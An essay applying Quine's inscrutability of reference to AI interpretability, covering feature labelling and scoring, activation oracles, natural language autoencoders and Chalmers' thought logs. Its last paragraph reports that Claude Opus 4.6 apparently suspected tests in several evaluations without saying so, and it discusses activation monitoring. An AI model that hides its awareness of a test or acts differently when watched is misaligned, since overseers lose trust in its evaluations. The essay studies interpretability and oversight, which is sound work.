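In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose a mathematical account of exactly what makes some ways of dividing up the world better than others. They begin with a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. They ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that one of her concepts has a counterpart in another agent Bob's model.

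Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of two observations, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each explains them with a latent variable, which is something they don't observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | Λ) = *P*(*X₁* | Λ) *P*(*X₂* | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*) for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*.

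Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. We can tell its species and whether its ears are up from a photograph of its head, and its species and whether its tail is up from a photograph of its tail. Ears and tail are each up half the time, independently of each other and of the species. The head photograph has a 1/4 chance of showing a cat with its ears up, and the tail photograph has a 1/4 chance of showing a cat with its tail up. If the photographs were independent, both would happen 1/16 of the time, but they happen together 1/8 of the time because both depend on the species. Once we know that the animal is a cat, each chance is 1/2 and the joint chance is their product, 1/4. Species therefore meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because we can tell the species from either photograph.

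The main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. The exact case has a short proof. Let Bob's latent, *M*, meet the mediation condition, and let Alice's, Λ, meet the redundancy condition, so that Λ equals both *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*). Given *M*, the observations *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, so *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*) are independent too. Λ is therefore independent of itself given *M*. This can happen only if Λ has just one possible value once *M* is known, so *M* determines Λ.

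If Alice's latent is species, she can therefore be sure that Bob's model contains it, as long as Bob's latent explains the connection between the photographs. If Bob's latent records both the species and the position of the ears, for example, Alice can recover hers by ignoring the ears. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his latent, and Alice's has to be recoverable from each.

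The result still holds with small errors. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then 1,000 times more. The two batches usually have the same majority result, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

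This gives a principled reason to expect different networks to share some of their variables, provided that they explain the same observations in the way the theorem requires. It therefore bears on which features a network has. For reference, the important point is that two natural latents over the same observations always determine each other. We can see what this allows by renaming the values of the species variable:

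| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | yes | yes |
| Cat or dog, and position of the ears | yes | no |
| Undetached cat part or undetached dog part | yes | yes |
| Cherry when there is a cat, tree when there is a dog | yes | yes |

The first, third and fourth variables carry the same information, because each takes one value when the animal is a cat and another when it is a dog. The probabilities in both conditions depend only on this information. So the theorem guarantees that Alice can translate Bob's variable into hers, but not that the two variables refer to the same thing. If Bob's variable were about undetached parts, the translation would still work perfectly and neither of them would notice a difference. The theorem addresses the worry that agents' concepts might have no counterparts in each other, but it doesn't resolve the inscrutability of reference,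 which arises even when their concepts match perfectly.

A more ambitious proposal would apply the two conditions to pieces of a cat instead of photographs of it. We can read the cat's genome from a tissue sample of its ear or its heart. Once we know the genome, we learn less about one sample from the other, so the genome is roughly a natural latent over the samples. It extends through the whole cat, including the heart, and lasts for the cat's whole life. If "cat" referred to everything over which such a latent extends, it would refer to whole, lasting cats and not to time-slices or cats without hearts. Wentworth and Lorell don't propose this, and it needs some repairs, since identical twins share a genome and so do the two halves of a cat that has been cut in two. It would also make the referent of the cat feature depend on tissue that has never been photographed, so we would still need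 a reason to think that the reference of an image network's feature extends as far as the genome does.

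## What does an English label for a feature settle?

A network can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. This produces a list that pairs features with English words and phrases, much as the linguist's dictionary pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit". We can treat the list as a translation manual and ask what the usual checks could show.

### How a language model labels a feature

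*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two labelling systems as dominant. OpenAI published one in 2023. The research group EleutherAI built the other, Delphi, which made scoring about 150 times cheaper. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, explain how EleutherAI's method works:

1. They run the network on ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
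2. They show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe what the passages have in common.
3. They give this description to a scorer, which is also a language model, and test how well it can use the description to predict which new passages activate the feature.

The choice of passages affects the label. If the researchers show only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the label tends to be specific but miss weaker activations. If they sample evenly across activation strengths, the label can be too vague to be useful.

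Researchers have several ways to score a label. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the scorer only predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer takes passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label.

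These scores all concern inputs. Paulo and colleagues also found a feature that makes a model write words to do with reputation, although no simple description fits the passages that activate it. For such features they proposed intervention scoring. They raise the feature while the model writes, and measure how much the resulting text increases the probability that the scorer gives to the label *z*:

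average of log *p*(*z* | text with the feature raised) − average of log *p*(*z* | ordinary text)

### Could "cat" get a better score than "undetached cat part"?

Suppose we use detection to test two labels for a cat feature, with 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. With the label "cat", the scorer classifies 95 of each correctly, for an average accuracy of 0.95. With the label "undetached cat part", the scorer looks for mentions of body parts. It accepts 60 of the activating passages, mostly ones that mention paws and tails, and correctly rejects 98 of the others, for an average accuracy of 0.79.

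This does not show that the feature refers to cats rather than undetached cat parts, because the scorer has not applied the rival reading. On that reading, the word "cat" in the passages also refers to undetached cat parts, so "The cat slept on the windowsill" is about them even though it mentions no paws. If we explained this to the scorer, it could sort the passages exactly as it did with the label "cat" and get the same score.

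Intervention scoring could also give the labels different scores. Suppose that raising the feature increases the probability of "cat" from 0.001 to 0.1, and that of "undetached cat part" from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. The scores are then log 100 ≈ 4.6 and log 10 ≈ 2.3. The gap reflects how people write, since cat stories often contain the word "cat" and hardly anyone outside philosophy writes "undetached cat part".

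Even ordinary rewording of a label can change its score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) paraphrased labels and scored the same features again. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, with 1 meaning that rewording made no difference. On the two language models they tested, the results were 0.82 and 0.93 for detection but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A gap between the fuzzing scores for "cat" and "undetached cat part" would therefore mean little, because the scores for two everyday synonyms might differ as much.

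Equal scores can be misleading too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the fuzzing tests that the website Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The site had cropped most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked averaged 0.979 accuracy, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. This rule would give the labels "cat", "undetached cat part" and "carburettor" the same score, because it ignores the labels.

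Chen recommends checking that a score falls when we shuffle the labels among the features. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. This is good evidence that those labels carry information about the features. But shuffling replaces "cat" with an unrelated label like "carburettor", so the check can't distinguish "cat" from a rival label that applies in exactly the same cases and therefore carries the same information.

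Scoring does catch labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that broad labels do badly when a model uses them to write new activating examples, and narrow labels do badly when it uses them to recognise existing examples. If the label for a cat feature is "pet", the model will write about dogs. If it is "Siamese cat", the model will miss the tabbies. "Undetached cat part", read as its defender intends, is neither too broad nor too narrow, so scoring would not reject it.

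A researcher could deliberately favour "cat" by deducting points from labels with complicated definitions. David Lewis might approve, since he thought natural things make better referents. But the researcher would have to defend Lewis's theory, because no prediction about the network would justify the deduction.

### Tools that turn activations into sentences

A label describes one feature wherever it is active. Some newer tools describe a model's whole internal state at one point in a text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer English questions about another model's activations. They tested an oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. Oracles often give answers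 that nobody can check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic.

An oracle needs training examples with known answers. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that learns mostly without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbalizer *V*, turns a list of activations *h* into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor *R*, tries to rebuild *h* from the English alone. Training reduces the average of

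‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

The main score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were informative, using five tasks whose answers they already knew. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though in one case only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details.

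Another experiment tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's later behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time.

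Anthropic's J-lens produces words instead of paragraphs. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. They judged it by how reliably it produced the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" when a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas.

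These tests can show that a description is wrong about Texas or a mouse. They can't show whether "rabbit" in a description refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, and for the reconstruction score we can prove this. Take "ct", the imaginary word for a 99% cat part, and let *T* be the operation that swaps "cat" and "ct" wherever either occurs in a text. Applying *T* twice restores the original. Now build a new verbalizer that applies *T* to the old one's descriptions, and a new reconstructor that applies *T* to a description before reading it. The rebuilt activations are

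*R*(*T*(*T*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

so the score is exactly the same. One tool describes the model as thinking about cats, and the other describes it as thinking about cts.

The swap could just as well exchange "cat" and "cherry". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the activations. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, they first trained both models on summaries written in ordinary English by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. If the summaries had used "ct" for "cat", the finished tool would probably have done so too.

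They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mainly on their ordinary meaning. This gives us good reason to trust the tool's use of "cat" as much as anyone else's. But the French word "chat" doesn't help us choose between cats and cat parts, since a rival reading can apply to it too.

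### The same problem in English

When we say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, we use an English word to state its reference. In "Ontological Relativity", Quine compared this to stating an object's position, which we can do only relative to a coordinate system. He thought questions about reference likewise make sense only relative to a background language, into which we translate the words we are asking about.

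We can then ask what "rabbit" refers to in English. The evidence about an English speaker fits rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts equally well, as it does for a speaker of an unknown language. We usually translate a neighbour's "rabbit" as our own "rabbit", but we could translate it as "rabbit stage" and adjust the neighbour's other words to match. Quine concluded that the reference of even our own words is inscrutable if we ask about it in an absolute sense. Answering in a further background language only raises the same question about that language. In practice, he wrote, we stop by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value".

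The label "cat" settles how to translate a feature into English. If the label is right, "dog" and "fur texture" are wrong, and experiments can show that they are. An English speaker who takes "cat" at face value can also say that the feature refers to cats. But the label can't be evidence against someone who reads the word "cat" differently, because they will read the label differently too.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use Quine's argument to warn that an AI system may speak English without meaning what we mean. They propose looking for shared concepts and not just shared words. This is sensible advice about a classifier that has learned to call snow "wolf", since tests can reveal that its concept differs from ours. But it doesn't answer Quine, whose argument also applies to two neighbours whose concepts have exactly the same structure.

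### Davidson on what the manuals share

Donald Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is inscrutable, but thought Quine was wrong to make reference relative to a background language. In "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979), he supposed that every object has exactly one shadow. We can then take "Wilt" to refer to a man called Wilt or to his shadow, and "Wilt is tall" is true in the same circumstances either way, as long as in the second case we take "is tall" to apply to the shadows of tall things. Davidson argued that choosing a translation manual determines only how we will answer questions about reference. It can't determine what "Wilt" refers to, because the words in the manual can be reinterpreted in the same way.

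For Davidson, the facts about meaning are whatever all adequate manuals have in common. He often compared choosing a manual to choosing a temperature scale. When a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it only rises from 50 to 68. The doubling depends on the scale, while the amount of warming is the same on both. Similarly, "Wilt is tall" is true in the same circumstances and has the same consequences under all adequate manuals, which differ only in whether "Wilt" refers to a man or a shadow.

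On this view, if one researcher labels a feature "cat" and another labels it "undetached cat part", they are not really disagreeing, as long as each adjusts the rest of their interpretation to fit. Both expect the same inputs to activate the feature and the same effects from steering it.

Realists object that this leaves nobody referring to anything in particular. The manuals share no assignment of objects to words, so if the facts are only what the manuals share, it is not a fact that "Wilt" refers to Wilt. Yet "Wilt is tall" seems to be true *because* "Wilt" refers to a certain man and that man is tall. Davidson reversed this explanation. He thought the evidence for an interpretation comes from whole sentences, and that we postulate the reference of words to explain how the truth of sentences depends on their structure. Any assignment that gives the right results for sentences serves this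 purpose.

John Searle's "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987) makes the realist complaint from the first-person point of view. Searle says he knows he means rabbits, not rabbit stages, when he says "rabbit", so a theory on which there is no difference between the two must have left something out. Davidson had already rejected this kind of argument because he thought meaning is public. He held that if all the evidence leaves a question about meaning open, the speaker has no private answer to it.

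Searle's objection is hard to dismiss, because it seems obvious that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Quine's later view offers one explanation of why it seems obvious, that reference within our own language is trivial. Anyone who reinterprets "rabbit" has to do so everywhere, so "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true on every reading. But a realist will say that this explanation leaves out what makes the word about one thing rather than another.

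Even if Searle is right about people, we can't use his argument to interpret a feature, because a researcher can't observe a feature in the first person. If a language model prints "I mean cats, not cat parts", someone who thinks its word "cat" refers to cat parts can interpret this as "I mean cat parts, not parts of cat parts" and agree with it.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of active features would not tell us enough. If a system's features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system believes what it represents or has it as a goal. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false.

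Chalmers proposes a thought log, which would record an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving its queen to a certain square will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also record which attitudes are reasons for which others. No existing method can produce such a log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He discusses partial steps, such as a method that finds features for a person and a country and uses the connection between them to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

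For the format, he borrows a suggestion from David Lewis. An entry states that the system believes or desires something, to what degree and when, and gives a sentence that expresses it. The sentence may be in our language or the system's. If it is in ours, the log is another translation manual. Imagine part of a log for a self-driving car:

| Entry | Standard reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
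| Judgement, credence 0.9 | There is a cat in the road | There is an animal in the road composed of undetached cat parts |
| Goal | Not to hit any cat | Not to hit any animal composed of undetached cat parts |
| Action | Brake | Brake |

The credence, the times, the distinction between judgement and goal, the connections between them, and the action are the same on both readings. The sentences differ, but they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Whether the first two entries change depends on what propositions are. If a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true, the entries are the same on both readings. If propositions are made up of concepts, the entries differ, because only one reading includes the concept of an undetached part.

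Someone who wants a log that doesn't depend on the choice of reading could therefore record sets of possible worlds, which is close to what Davidson thought was factual. But every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so the log would have the same entry for the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 and the belief that there are infinitely many primes. To tell them apart, we could also record which internal states the system used, without saying what each state refers to.

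A more serious problem is that a log could list the wrong beliefs and desires and still fit the system's behavior. On one principle Chalmers discusses, a system desires an outcome, roughly, if its actions would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. Suppose the car brakes for a cat. It may want to keep the cat safe and believe that braking will do that, or it may want to hit the cat and believe that braking will make that happen, and either combination explains the braking.

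These interpretations swap whole beliefs and goals, and the sentences in the log would be true in different circumstances under each. We can also test the second one. If the state that supposedly represents hitting a cat is active when the car has stopped safely and inactive after a collision, we have probably misread it. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information the state carries. Here, the combination favours the interpretation that the car wants the cat to be safe.

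A system's surroundings can also change its log entries. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If one of two identical systems were on Earth and the other on that planet, their logs might mention different liquids. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings when we write the log, or using a description such as "the clear liquid around here". A chemist can tell the two liquids apart, unlike Quine's alternatives.

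### Protecting cats or cat time-slices

Suppose a robot runs an animal shelter, and its log gives its goal as "Protect cats". Would it matter if the right entry were "Protect cat time-slices"? It depends on what protecting a time-slice involves, since a slice lasts only an instant. Here are three possibilities:

- The robot tries to produce as many healthy slices as possible, which means the greatest total amount of healthy cat life.
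- The robot tries to spare the slices that exist now from pain.
- The robot tries to ensure that each slice has healthy later counterparts, that is, later slices of the same cat.

The robot now has two choices to make. The first is whether to spend money on an operation that gives an old cat two more healthy years or on breeding a kitten that will live for fifteen. The second is whether to vaccinate a cat, which hurts for a moment and prevents a disease next year.

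| Goal | Operation or new kitten? | Vaccinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the cats in the shelter | operation | yes |
| Produce the most healthy slices | kitten | yes |
| Spare present slices from pain | neither | no |
| Secure healthy later counterparts | operation | yes |

The robot that wants the most healthy slices and the robot that wants to spare present slices from pain would both act differently from one that protects cats. Their goals are therefore not Quinean rivals to "Protect cats", since Quinean rivals would fit all the same evidence. A researcher can test for these goals by giving the robot's network simulated choices. Such tests may be necessary even if the robot has behaved perfectly so far, since it may never have had to choose between getting an old cat an operation and replacing it with a kitten.

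In both cases, a robot that aims to secure healthy later counterparts makes the same choice as one that aims to protect cats. If we define the first goal carefully enough, the two robots will make the same choice in every other case too, including ones nobody has thought of. The first goal is a Quinean rival to the second only if the choices always match, and then the cats are equally safe with either robot. If two descriptions of a goal would ever lead a system to act differently, which one is right is an ordinary question about the system, even if it is hard to answer.

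Evaluations can be hard to interpret because a system may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, their tool's descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected a test. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned this in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a related reason to monitor activations directly: newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Such a monitor works equally well whether "test" refers to tests or to time-slices of tests, but it has to be right about whether the model suspects one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only indirectly, for example by making the prompts more realistic and seeing whether the signs of suspicion became less common.
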